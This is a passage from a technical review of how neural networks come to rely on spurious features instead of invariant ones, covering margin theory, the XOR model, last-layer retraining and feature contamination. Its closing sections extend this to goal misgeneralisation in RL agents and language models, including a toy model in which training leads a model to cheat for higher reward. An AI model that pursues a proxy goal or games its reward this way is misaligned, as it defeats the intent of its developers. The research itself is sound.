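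Suppose the input has one linear coordinate, x₁, equal to y, and 49 slab coordinates, each 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 for positive ones. The boundary x₁ = 0 is 1 away from every example. But each positive example is √(2² + 49) ≈ 7.3 away from each negative one, so a boundary halfway between the classes would be about 3.6 away from every example. Ignoring the slabs therefore reduces the input-space margin by more than two thirds.

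The normalised margin divides the output by the size of the parameters instead. By the cancellation argument above, the network with the largest normalised margin on these points ignores all 49 slabs. Bending the boundary around them requires extra hidden units, which increase the parameter norm too much for the added distance to raise the normalised margin. The two margins coincide for a linear classifier but can favour different features in a network, where gradient descent is sensitive to the normalised margin.

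A network can therefore maximise its margin by the measure relevant to training and still be vulnerable to small changes in its inputs. Shah and colleagues found that applying the same small change to every input sharply reduced a network's accuracy. For networks trained on the paired images, more than 99% of the change fell on the digit.

### When noise hides the invariant feature

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, use another measure of simplicity, a feature's noise-to-signal ratio. They study a two-layer network trained with squared loss, where each example is the sum of an invariant vector v_inv, a spurious vector v_sp and Gaussian noise. The ratio for a feature with vector v is R = σ/‖v‖, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise along that feature. A feature with a lower ratio counts as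 simpler.

Early in training, such a network is nearly linear. With two balanced classes and two backgrounds, the spurious feature's contribution to the output grows faster than the invariant feature's when B²(2p − 1) > 1, where B is now ‖v_sp‖/‖v_inv‖. This is the same condition as in the analysis of statistical skew.

Their main theorem describes the network after a number of steps proportional to (d log d)/η, when the nearly linear model has converged. If the minority's share of the data shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, then on majority examples the invariant feature contributes at most about

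√2 R_sp/R_inv

to an output whose target is +1 or −1. If R_sp is far below both R_inv and 1, the spurious feature therefore determines almost all of the output.

Least squares shows why. Let a and b be the contributions of the invariant and spurious features. With no minority examples, the average squared error is

(1 − a − b)² + a²R_inv² + b²R_sp².

For R_inv = 1 and R_sp = 0.1, the minimum is at a ≈ 0.01 and b ≈ 0.98. Both features indicate the label, so the model uses the one that adds less noise.

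The ratio R_sp/R_inv determines the outcome by itself only when the minority is negligible. If 5% of examples have the wrong background, the same R_inv and R_sp as before give a ≈ 0.17 and b ≈ 0.74, and the model still gets most minority examples wrong. If both features are cleaner but the ratio is still 0.1, with R_inv = 0.3 and R_sp = 0.03, then a ≈ 0.68 and b ≈ 0.29, and the model gets most of them right. A noiseless invariant feature can never meet the condition, so the result belongs with the earlier explanation in which the invariant feature is only partly predictive.

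Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues also claim that the network will never learn the invariant features of the majority. Their theorem covers only one early point in training. For later training they rely on the usual informal argument that the majority's loss flattens and the network overfits the minority. Their claim can't hold in general, because the networks of Qiu and colleagues, trained on a steady supply of new examples, eventually fitted the invariant function perfectly even at a correlation strength of 0.99.

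The theory's account of early training has better support. A small network was trained on coloured digits, with 99.5% of the images in each class in that class's colour. For the first two epochs, its output depended almost entirely on colour. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues used such early outputs to sort each class into clusters, then sampled the smaller clusters more often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 83.0% on the digits and from 62.6% to 91.6% on Waterbirds.

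### Simplicity bias and good generalisation

Researchers cite simplicity bias more often to explain why neural networks work well than to explain why they fail. A large network can fit random labels, so something other than its capacity must explain why it does well on new data, and a preference for simple functions is a plausible candidate.

The two claims concern different tests. Ordinary test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so a simple spurious feature works as well on them as it did in training. The networks that relied on a single linear coordinate classified ordinary test examples perfectly, and only randomising that coordinate revealed their reliance on it. Paren compares the bias to Occam's razor, which helps when the intended function is the simplest one that fits and hurts when a simpler shortcut exists. If the linear coordinate were the invariant feature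 and the slabs were spurious, Morwani and colleagues' theorem would show that the network ignores every spurious feature.

Simplicity bias can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. The noisy linear coordinate lowered it by about five points. Paren found both effects in experiments on noisy parity functions. Transformers were more robust to noise than plain multi-layer networks, but had trouble learning complex features that predicted the label well, even with a lot of data. The plain networks overfitted more, but kept improving on complex features as the dataset grew. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

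Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features in real data are simple. This is easy to accept for a digit next to a photograph of a truck, but none of these theorems provides a way to count the linear pieces for a bird and the forest behind it.

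## Whether the invariant feature is learned later

The theorem about a linear coordinate and a slab covers data without a minority group. If the data include one, a network that has fitted the majority with the spurious feature still has high loss on the minority, and the gradient from those examples could lead it to learn the invariant feature. Whether this happens, and how long it takes, depends on the size of the minority and on how hard the invariant feature is to learn.

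### The XOR model

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a two-layer network through training on a task of this kind. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two:

y = −x₁x₂,

which is +1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 when they match. The third value, x₃, is the spurious feature. It equals y except on a fraction λ of examples, the minority group, where λ is less than ½. The remaining values are random noise.

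The first two values determine the label without error, and they have the same scale as x₃. The invariant feature is harder only because of its form. Neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label on its own, so x₃ is the only coordinate that helps a linear classifier. A ReLU network can compute the label exactly with four hidden units, since

y = |x₁ − x₂|/2 − |x₁ + x₂|/2

and each absolute value takes two units.

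The network's output is the average of a·max(0, w·x) over its hidden units. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers on the logistic loss, starting from small weights and drawing a new batch of examples at every step. Because no example is reused, memorising the minority examples does not help.

For each hidden unit, let w_sp be its weight on x₃ and w_sig the length of its weights along the direction that helps compute the XOR. That direction is (1, −1) if the unit's output weight a is positive and (1, 1) if a is negative.

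While the outputs are close to zero, every example has the same weight in the gradient, and the negative gradient for w_sp is about a(½ − λ). This raises w_sp in units with positive a and lowers it in units with negative a. Some units start with a w_sp of the wrong sign, but because w_sp is initially about √d times smaller than a, correcting the sign takes only about √(log d/d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate.

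Once the signs match, a larger a increases the gradient on w_sp, and a larger w_sp increases the gradient on a, so w_sp grows exponentially. After about (log log d)/η more steps, it is much larger than the unit's other weights. The network then predicts x₃ on almost every example, with positive margins on the majority and negative margins of similar size on the minority.

The XOR weight can also grow exponentially during this phase, but the initial pull on it is much smaller. A unit learns about the XOR only from examples where x₁ and x₂ decide whether the unit is active, which at the start is only about one example in √d. The pulls from the other examples cancel, much as they did for the slab.

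The third phase takes up most of training. If γ is the typical majority margin, w_sp now grows at a relative rate of about

1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)),

which shrinks as γ rises. The growth of w_sig slows in proportion to e^(−γ). Majority examples contribute little gradient because the network already classifies them confidently, and there are too few minority examples to make up the difference. In addition, x₃ now almost always decides whether a unit is active, so few examples remain from which the unit could learn the XOR.

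Theorem 3.2 proves that after about (log d)/η steps, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority. Glasgow had earlier shown that about this much training is enough to learn the XOR when x₃ is uninformative. The spurious feature therefore delays learning of the invariant one, but the theorem does not cover longer training.

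The theorem requires λ to be far below 1/log d, so the minority's share must shrink to zero as d grows. For reference, 1/log d is 0.22 when d = 100 and 0.07 when d is a million. The condition comes from the third phase. The growth rate of w_sp reaches zero when

γ = γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ),

and the proof needs w_sp to keep growing until γ is about log log d. That is possible only if λ is smaller than about 1/log d.

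### The crossing time

For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove what happens in the first two phases but not in the third. For the third, they analyse simplified equations for a single hidden unit, in which the size of a always equals w_sp. With no XOR weight, w_sp settles at √γ*. Each majority example then pulls on the output with strength λ and each minority example with strength 1 − λ. Weighted by its share of the data, each group contributes λ(1 − λ), so the total pull is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with ½ at the start of training.

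Lemma 5.1 concludes that w_sig grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

and overtakes w_sp at time

τ* = log(√γ*/w_sig(0)) / R,

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. This crossing is when the minority margin turns positive. If w_sig starts at 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| λ | γ* | R | τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 13 |
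| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, the crossing would take about 250 steps for λ = 0.1 and 1,200 for λ = 0.01. Both counts start once w_sp has settled, and w_sp would take another 11 to 13 time units to grow to that point from 0.01.

In the XOR model, w_sig grows in proportion to its current size, so if it starts small, the network misclassifies the minority for a long time. The four-point model has no such delay when its features have the same scale.

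The formula makes sense only for small λ. R is largest at λ ≈ 0.18 and falls to zero as λ approaches ½, which would mean that a network never learns the XOR when x₃ is pure noise. R falls to zero because the simplified equations tie the output weight to w_sp, which vanishes in that case. In a real network, the output weight can also grow along with w_sig. The equations also treat the proof's upper bound on the growth of w_sig as its actual rate, so the real crossing could come later.

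Simulations with d = 100 and 1,000 and between 10 and 100 hidden units support the general picture. When λ was large enough, several units began to learn the XOR (around step 500 in one set of runs), and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It also kept the spurious feature, since other units continued to represent x₃. All of these results are for Boolean inputs with one invariant and one spurious feature.

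### Harder features and separate units

Qiu and colleagues had earlier found similar behaviour with more complicated features. They trained a two-layer network of 100 units on a steady supply of new examples. The invariant and spurious features were parities or staircase functions of separate sets of bits. They measured how long the network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the invariant feature.

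The simpler the spurious feature, the longer it delayed learning of the invariant feature, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the invariant one caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference until the two features agreed on about 80% of examples, above which training time rose steeply. On datasets of limited size, the delay became a lasting loss of accuracy, and many of the networks trained on parities never learned much of the invariant feature.

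For parities, the sizes of the first gradients explain the order of learning. If the spurious parity has s bits, the invariant one has c bits and the input has n bits in all, the spurious feature's initial gradient is larger by a factor of roughly

(2p − 1) n^((c − s)/2),

where p is the share of examples on which the features agree. With s = 4 and c = 10, as in several of the experiments, this is about n³ when the correlation is strong.

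The delay continues after the network has learned the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues assume that one part of the network makes the best possible predictions from the spurious feature while the rest still outputs about zero. They show that the gradient toward the invariant feature is then 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.36 for a 10% minority and 0.04 for a 1% minority. It is also the ratio of 2λ(1 − λ) to ½ in the XOR model.

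To explain why the spurious feature persists, they write the loss in terms of the contributions γ_inv and γ_sp that the two features make to a majority margin:

p log(1 + e^(−(γ_inv + γ_sp))) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^(−(γ_inv − γ_sp))).

When γ_inv = 0, the best γ_sp is log(p/(1 − p)), or 2.20 for p = 0.9. Setting the derivative to zero shows that as γ_inv grows without limit, the best γ_sp falls to half that value, or 1.10, which is also where the spurious weight settles in the four-point model. Qiu and colleagues write that the best γ_sp falls to zero, which understates their argument for persistence. However well the network learns the invariant feature, a positive contribution from the spurious one still lowers the loss.

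The experiments mostly agree. When the correlation was strong, a new classifier fitted to the hidden units could still recover the spurious feature after the network had trained for a long time. When the features agreed on only about 60% of examples, the network gradually lost some of this information.

Qiu and colleagues also found that, in the Boolean tasks, hidden units that first learned the spurious bits kept large weights on them, while other units later developed large weights on the invariant bits. This is direct evidence that separate parts of the network represent the two features.

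Their evidence from images is weaker. They fitted one new last layer to predict the invariant feature and another to predict the spurious feature, then counted the units with large weights in each. On Waterbirds, 135 units had large weights for the bird, 72 for the background, and 6 for both. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its final layer, so two random sets of those sizes would share about 5. On the celebrity faces, the overlap was 12, and two random sets would share about 10. We would therefore expect a small overlap even if training did nothing to separate the features.

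The order of learning matters for methods that use an early version of a network to guess which examples belong to the minority. These methods worked on parities, where the network learned the spurious feature well before the invariant one. On staircase functions, it learned both at the same time. The guessed and true minority groups then shared less than half of their combined members, and giving the guessed examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that common benchmarks make such methods look better than they are because the benchmarks' spurious features are unusually simple.

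### Features a network has learned but does not use

A network may represent the invariant feature well and still predict poorly on the minority. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this by training a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then evaluating it on normal images and on images with a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

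| Background agrees with label in training | Normal test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without minority examples recognised birds well when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output on an image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Many errors on minority examples therefore seem to arise because the background contributes more to the output than the bird does.

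This suggests a simple remedy, which they call deep feature reweighting. They retrain only the last layer on groups of equal size, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did. The new layer is a logistic regression, fitted to a small dataset kept separate from the training data. Deep feature reweighting matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks.

The Waterbirds result is limited because the network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds there. Qiu and colleagues report that a network starting from random weights fails to learn the bird feature on Waterbirds at all.

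Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks without pretraining on paired images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature. The bottom half showed another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle, and always matched the label. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, a new classifier fitted to the network's last-layer features could classify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone.

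When the halves always agreed, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. The new classifier still worked well for digits and clothing, but not for vehicles. The difficult case therefore combined a perfect correlation with a large difference in complexity. The result is similar in the XOR model when there is no minority, because R is then zero and the crossing never happens.

In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) use a simple model to explain why ordinary training learns both invariant and spurious features. The invariant feature disagrees with the label at a fixed rate α, and the spurious feature disagrees at a rate β that varies between environments. Both rates are below ½, and the average β is lower than α. They prove that gradient descent increases the weights on both features at every step, and that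 the weight on the spurious feature increases more.

The theorem covers a simpler case, in which the activation is linear and so the whole network is linear. The first gradient on each feature is proportional to that feature's correlation with the label. In one of the paper's simulations, α is 0.25 and β averages 0.15, which gives a correlation of 0.5 for the invariant feature and 0.7 for the spurious one. The spurious feature grows faster because it is the better predictor. In the original puzzle α is zero, so the invariant feature would grow faster in this model.

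Chen and colleagues also studied invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a classifier unless its last layer is optimal in every training environment. They prove that a strong penalty applied from the start prevents the network from learning either feature. If the penalty is added after enough ordinary training, the next step raises the invariant weight and lowers the spurious one. Like last-layer retraining, the method therefore depends on features that ordinary training has already learned.

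In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later applied last-layer retraining to medical data. The method could improve worst-group accuracy, but the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) gives one reason why retraining the last layer may not fully remove a network's reliance on a spurious feature. Image networks usually average each feature over all positions in the picture before the last layer. A digit and an object in different places may activate separate parts of the network's internal map, but averaging mixes them. On images that combined CIFAR-10 objects with digits, retraining the last layer increased independence from the digit, by one measure, from 69.9% to 81.6%. The new layer could not fully separate features that the averaging had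 already combined.

### Features uncorrelated with the label

If every hidden unit responds to both the bird and the background, changing the last layer can't remove the background's influence. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that training can produce such units even when the background is uncorrelated with the label.

In their model, each input is a sum of perpendicular feature vectors. An invariant feature j has coefficient y·z_j and a background feature j has coefficient z_j, where y is the label and each z_j is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of y. At test time, the background coefficients become negative and everything else stays the same. The invariant features are enough to classify every example, so none of the earlier explanations applies.

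They train a two-layer ReLU network with the hinge loss and weight decay. Early in training, each hidden unit comes to respond to one class and is almost always inactive on the other. The pull on its weight for background feature j is proportional to

average of z_j over active examples of its own class − average of z_j over active examples of the other class,

where inactive examples count as zero. The second average is close to zero because the unit is rarely active on the other class, so the weight on the background grows. In a linear network, both classes contribute equally and the two averages cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear network does not acquire these weights.

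To see how this causes errors, suppose a unit for the positive class has a weight of 1 on an invariant feature and 0.8 on a background feature. On a positive training example with both coefficients equal to 1, the unit's input is 1.8. If the background coefficient changes to −1, the input drops to 0.2. If the background weight were above 1, the unit would output zero, and the network would lose the information that the unit carries about the invariant feature. The theorem shows that the training loss approaches zero while the loss after the shift stays constant, up to logarithmic factors. A hinge loss of 1 corresponds to an output of zero, so the loss after the shift can come from low-confidence outputs rather than systematic predictions of the wrong class.

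The argument depends on the background coefficients being positive on average. If they averaged zero in training, then training would barely move the weights of a unit active on all the examples of one class toward the background. The network also has no bias terms, so it may partly be learning to use the average background as a substitute for one.

Feature contamination may help explain why Nagarajan and colleagues' network lost accuracy on greenish photographs of cats and dogs, and why their CIFAR-10 control network was not fully robust. Nobody has tested this explanation on those datasets.

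Zhang and colleagues' evidence from large networks is less direct. They took pretrained image models such as CLIP. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions and is unusually robust to changes in the data. They trained new networks with the same architecture to reproduce these models' internal representations on a narrower set of images. The new networks did about as well as the originals on similar images, but they recovered only about half of the originals' advantage over ordinary networks on shifted versions of ImageNet.

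The experiment does not rule out spurious correlations as an explanation for this gap. The paper argues that they can't explain it, because any that exist in the original representation should affect both networks. But the background may help to predict the representation itself on the narrower training set, and a new network could learn that shortcut even if the original did not use it.

These results also complicate the explanation for last-layer retraining. In Qiu and colleagues' Boolean tasks, a new last layer could reduce the weights on the units that carried the spurious feature, because different units carried the invariant one, but in the contamination model the same units carry both. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, with only preliminary evidence, that pretraining on diverse data keeps the uncorrelated features but represents them more linearly. If so, a new last layer could discount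 them more easily, which would help explain why the method works well on pretrained networks.

### Training networks to learn more features

When a network has not learned the invariant feature, retraining its last layer can't help, so some methods try to make it learn more features first. Chen and colleagues propose a method that trains in rounds and, after each one, separates the training examples the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. The next round minimises the largest loss among the groups of misclassified examples, while keeping the loss low on the examples the network already classifies correctly. The method improved the results of several methods for learning invariant classifiers on Colored MNIST and on six datasets with real changes in distribution.

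That approach needs misclassified examples, and there may be none if the spurious feature always predicts the label correctly in training. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied this case with Shah and colleagues' paired images of digits and vehicles.

Yunis trained a four-layer network and computed the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix. The three input directions with the largest singular values in each matrix were used to estimate which features the network relied on most. Yunis then trained a new network from new random weights, removing any component of its weights along those directions during training. Each further round excluded three more directions per matrix.

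The first networks depended entirely on the digit. Swapping it for the other digit produced an error rate of nearly 100%, while swapping the vehicle had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle caused errors on more than 60% of images. Performance on ordinary validation images got worse, since vehicles are harder to recognise. Removing the previous directions from the gradient as one long vector, rather than as separate matrices, did not produce this shift towards the vehicle.

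A linear classifier fitted to the middle layers identified the vehicle with 65.1% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds. The late-round figure varied by about 4 points between runs, so the evidence that later networks represented vehicles better is weaker than the evidence that they used them more. Nothing in the training data identifies the vehicle as the invariant feature, so choosing between the early and late networks would still require examples where the digit and vehicle disagree.

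Forbidding directions did not help much on a larger task. Yunis trained groups of image networks on small ImageNet pictures, combined the features within each group, and fitted a linear classifier to a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Groups that differed only in their random starting weights reached 29.8% accuracy, and those with forbidden directions reached 30.4%. A more direct method, which penalised similarity between the networks' internal representations, reached 35.7%. These results are evidence that diverse features transfer better to a new task, but the test did not include a known spurious feature.

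The similarity penalty did not help language models. Yunis trained groups of small models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The average loss was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 without it. The penalty made the internal representations less similar, but the gradients from the prediction task remained similar across models. Yunis concludes that the models lowered the penalty by rearranging their representations while still making much the same predictions.

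## From spurious features to misgeneralised goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of labels. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts it to raise the expected return, where the return is the total reward over an episode. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

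Langosco and colleagues reported the standard example in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent could still get through the level, but it ran to the end instead of to the coin.

In the analogy with spurious features, the intended goal, reaching the coin, is the invariant feature because it earns reward in training and afterwards. The proxy goal, reaching the end of the level, is the spurious feature, and levels that separate the two goals are the minority group. Another premise, often unstated, is that training on reward selects among policies roughly as gradient descent selects among classifiers.

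Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents without a minority group, so the original puzzle does not arise. It would arise only if some training levels penalised running to the end. Without minority examples, the max-margin classifier for the four-point dataset uses both features, and its margin on an example where they disagree is (1 − B²)/(1 + B²), which is negative whenever the spurious feature has the larger scale. The linear theory would therefore lead us to expect an agent to follow the easier of two perfect cues.

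### When separating levels are rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a theorem about training with a few such levels. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a return on the intended goal more than C below the best achievable, where returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

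Suppose training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment and loses more than βC of the intended return there.

A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is enough for the proof. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the rest, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a policy could come within 1% of the best training return and still lose more than half of the available return in deployment.

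The theorem shows that such a policy is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that they do not model inductive bias, so the theorem, unlike the supervised ones, does not explain why training would produce this policy rather than an equally good one that goes to the cheese. The cause of failure also differs from geometric skew, where the classifier fits every minority example. Here the policy may fail on every separating level, and training stops before the loss matters.

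Their remedy changes the training objective. The regret of a policy on a level is the best possible return minus the policy's return. Minimax regret training aims to minimise the policy's regret when an adversary chooses the levels. If the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary can move the cheese far enough from the corner to make the policy's regret high.

By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best intended return under every distribution of levels. In the main setting, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level. When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, there may be no policy with zero regret, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

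In experiments on randomly generated grid worlds, the standard method of sampling levels from a fixed distribution produced goal misgeneralisation. Methods that search for high-regret levels were more robust, although they did not always find minimax policies.

The adversary has much the same effect as balancing the groups, but it doesn't need group labels. It can also generate new separating levels, which add constraints to the max-margin problem, whereas reweighting a fixed dataset leaves the max-margin solution unchanged. However, the method requires a simulator that can produce those levels and a reward that remains correct in them. If every level available before deployment had its coin on the right, the adversary could not find any separating levels.

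### An agent's data depend on its policy

A classifier receives the correct label for every training example, including those it gets wrong, but an agent learns only about the actions it tries. If it always runs to the end of a level, it may never learn that collecting a coin elsewhere gives a reward.

The four-point dataset makes the difference exact if we turn it into a one-step game. The policy chooses the label +1 or −1 and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. If the margin in a situation is m, the policy chooses correctly with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The expected reward is

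p/(1 + e^(−m_maj)) + (1 − p)/(1 + e^(−m_min)),

where p is again the majority's share. A situation pulls on its margin with strength q(1 − q) under this objective and 1 − q under logistic loss. The extra factor of q is the probability of trying the right action. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting traits affect later training, uses the general form of this rule in its toy models: an action's gradient is its probability times its advantage over the average reward.

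At the start q is one half in every situation, so the first step goes in the direction (1, (2p − 1)B), as it does for a classifier. This part of statistical skew carries over to the agent, but the later correction may not. Logistic loss gives the largest gradients on confidently misclassified examples, whereas under expected reward, when an agent chooses the right action 1% of the time, the gradient is 100 times smaller than it would be for a classifier.

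With p = 0.9 and B = 10, a classifier trained on exponential loss in small steps classifies every minority example correctly by t = 3.3. For a policy trained on expected reward, the minority margin falls at first, as it does for the classifier, but the gradient from minority examples then shrinks as fast as the gradient from majority examples. At t = 1,000,000 the minority margin is still about −18. Even without sampling noise, the policy keeps following the proxy for any realistic length of training.

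Practical algorithms reduce this problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. It usually divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation, which turns q(1 − q) into roughly √(q(1 − q)) for large groups. At q = 1% the pull is then 10 times weaker than a classifier's instead of 100 times, but there is no pull if none of the sampled answers is right.

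Success in one situation can also carry over to others, which in the one-step game can happen only through two shared weights. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies language models that have learned from a corpus of games to prefer a key, which usually works, over a hammer. Reinforcement learning weakened this preference when the corpus showed the hammer often enough, even though the agent used the key in most rewarded games. When the corpus showed a switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs that sampled small groups of attempts learned to switch, and training closed 83% of the gap to the optimal policy. When the switch was rarer, training strengthened the preference for the key.

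How often a run tried the hammer at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The share of separating situations matters here, as it does for classifiers, but seems to matter mostly by determining whether a run discovers the alternative anywhere.

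### Reward is not a margin

The max-margin theorems rely on a loss that keeps falling as the margin grows. In the one-step game, the expected reward lost also keeps falling as the margin grows. In a situation with margin m, it is 1/(1 + e^m), which, like the logistic loss, is close to e^(−m) when m is large. If an agent learns to choose correctly in every situation and training continues for long enough, the situations with the smallest margins will again dominate the gradient. Geometric skew could then operate as it does in a classifier.

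The calculation above shows that the agent may never reach this point. Many training runs also penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point, or reward it for staying somewhat random. Either can stop the margins from growing, much as weight decay and the margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues do.

The size of the reward matters too. A hard margin constraint doesn't depend on how bad an error is, but an agent's gradient is proportional to the reward at stake. A separating level with 100 times the reward of an ordinary one contributes 100 times as much to the gradient. Rare high-stakes situations could therefore correct a proxy that rare situations with ordinary stakes would not.

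Memorising the exceptions is probably harder for some agents than for classifiers. An agent that plays a newly generated level in every episode gains little from remembering old levels. The same is true of old examples in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, where every batch is new. Language models often train repeatedly on a fixed set of questions, so they can still memorise exceptions in the way that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed.

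### A goal is not a coordinate of the input

In the linear models, the weight on x_sp measures reliance on the spurious feature, but an agent's policy has no corresponding weight for "reach the end of the level". The policy may represent the end as something to reach, or it may just press the right-arrow key and jump over obstacles. Both policies behave the same way in the original CoinRun levels. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from shortcut policies. In their account, the shortcut in goal misgeneralisation is a reward function, which an agent can pursue by new means in new surroundings.

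Scale and linear separability have no obvious meaning for a reward function. Simplicity may carry over better, if we can measure it for policies. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use the local learning coefficient, λ. Roughly, λ is low when many nearby settings of a network's weights perform almost equally well.

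They study an idealised form of learning that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as experience accumulates. After n episodes, the probability near a given policy depends, to leading order, on

nG + λ log n,

where G is the policy's regret and lower values are more probable. (They also allow a constant that scales the first term, set to 1 here.) The first term grows faster, so learning favours a simple policy at first and switches later to a more complex one with less regret.

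Suppose the proxy policy has λ = 5 and the intended one has λ = 20 and no regret. If the proxy's regret is 0.1, the two are equal when 0.1n = 15 log n, which happens after about 1,040 episodes. If separating levels are a tenth as common, the regret drops to 0.01 and the switch to the intended policy comes after about 14,400 episodes. So a proxy that is nearly optimal because separating levels are rare, as in the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, would also last longer.

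Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in a grid world where the agent had to find cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimate of λ rose.

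Separating situations were not rare in this experiment, yet the agent still went through a stage that resembled the proxy before giving it up. Similarly, the network in the XOR model uses the spurious feature until the invariant one overtakes it. Agents therefore seem to learn in the same order as classifiers, at least in one small environment. However, the theory describes an idealised learner, and λ has to be measured around a policy that training has already found, so a designer can't use it to determine in advance whether "reach the coin" or "reach the end" is the simpler goal.

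### Language models do not start from zero

The convergence theorem of Soudry and colleagues gives the same final direction from any starting point, and many of the theorems about networks assume small random weights. Neither kind of result describes a language model at the start of reinforcement learning, because pretraining has already given the model useful features and behavioural tendencies.

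Geodesic's toy models show how much these tendencies could matter. In one example, a policy chooses among three ways of approaching a task. Pursuing the intended goal earns a reward of 1, as does pursuing a proxy, while the third approach fails. Since both successful approaches have the same advantage, the more common one receives the larger update, and its lead keeps growing.

Suppose a model succeeds on 6% of attempts by pursuing the intended goal and on 4% by pursuing the proxy, and fails on the other 90%. If training follows the exact gradient, then by the time the model succeeds on 99% of attempts, about 92% of its successes come from pursuing the intended goal. If the two starting percentages were swapped, about 92% would come from pursuing the proxy instead, but the reward record would be the same. When updates are based on small samples, luck in the first few steps can decide which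 goal dominates, even if both start with the same percentage.

The size of this effect depends on how the model represents its policy. If each approach's log-probability grew in proportion to its advantage, the ratio of 6 to 4 would never change. Geodesic acknowledges that the results depend on the chosen form of policy and do not show that language models have the same dynamics.

When rewards differ, the approach with the highest reward eventually dominates in this toy model. In Geodesic's example, honest attempts get an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of tasks, and cheating gets a reward of 1. A model that starts out rarely cheating first learns to make honest attempts, but with enough training it learns to cheat. Situations that separate the intended goal from the proxy would have the opposite effect, because they would give the intended goal a higher average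 reward. If such situations are rare, this advantage is small, and a proxy with a head start could dominate for a long time.

Evidence from real language models supports the general idea that a trait's starting frequency and its relation to reward both matter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of attempts with average advantage Ā. In this model, one batch raises the behaviour's log-weight by a constant times πĀ, the same product as in Geodesic's rule. The developers found that starting frequency and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than starting frequency alone.

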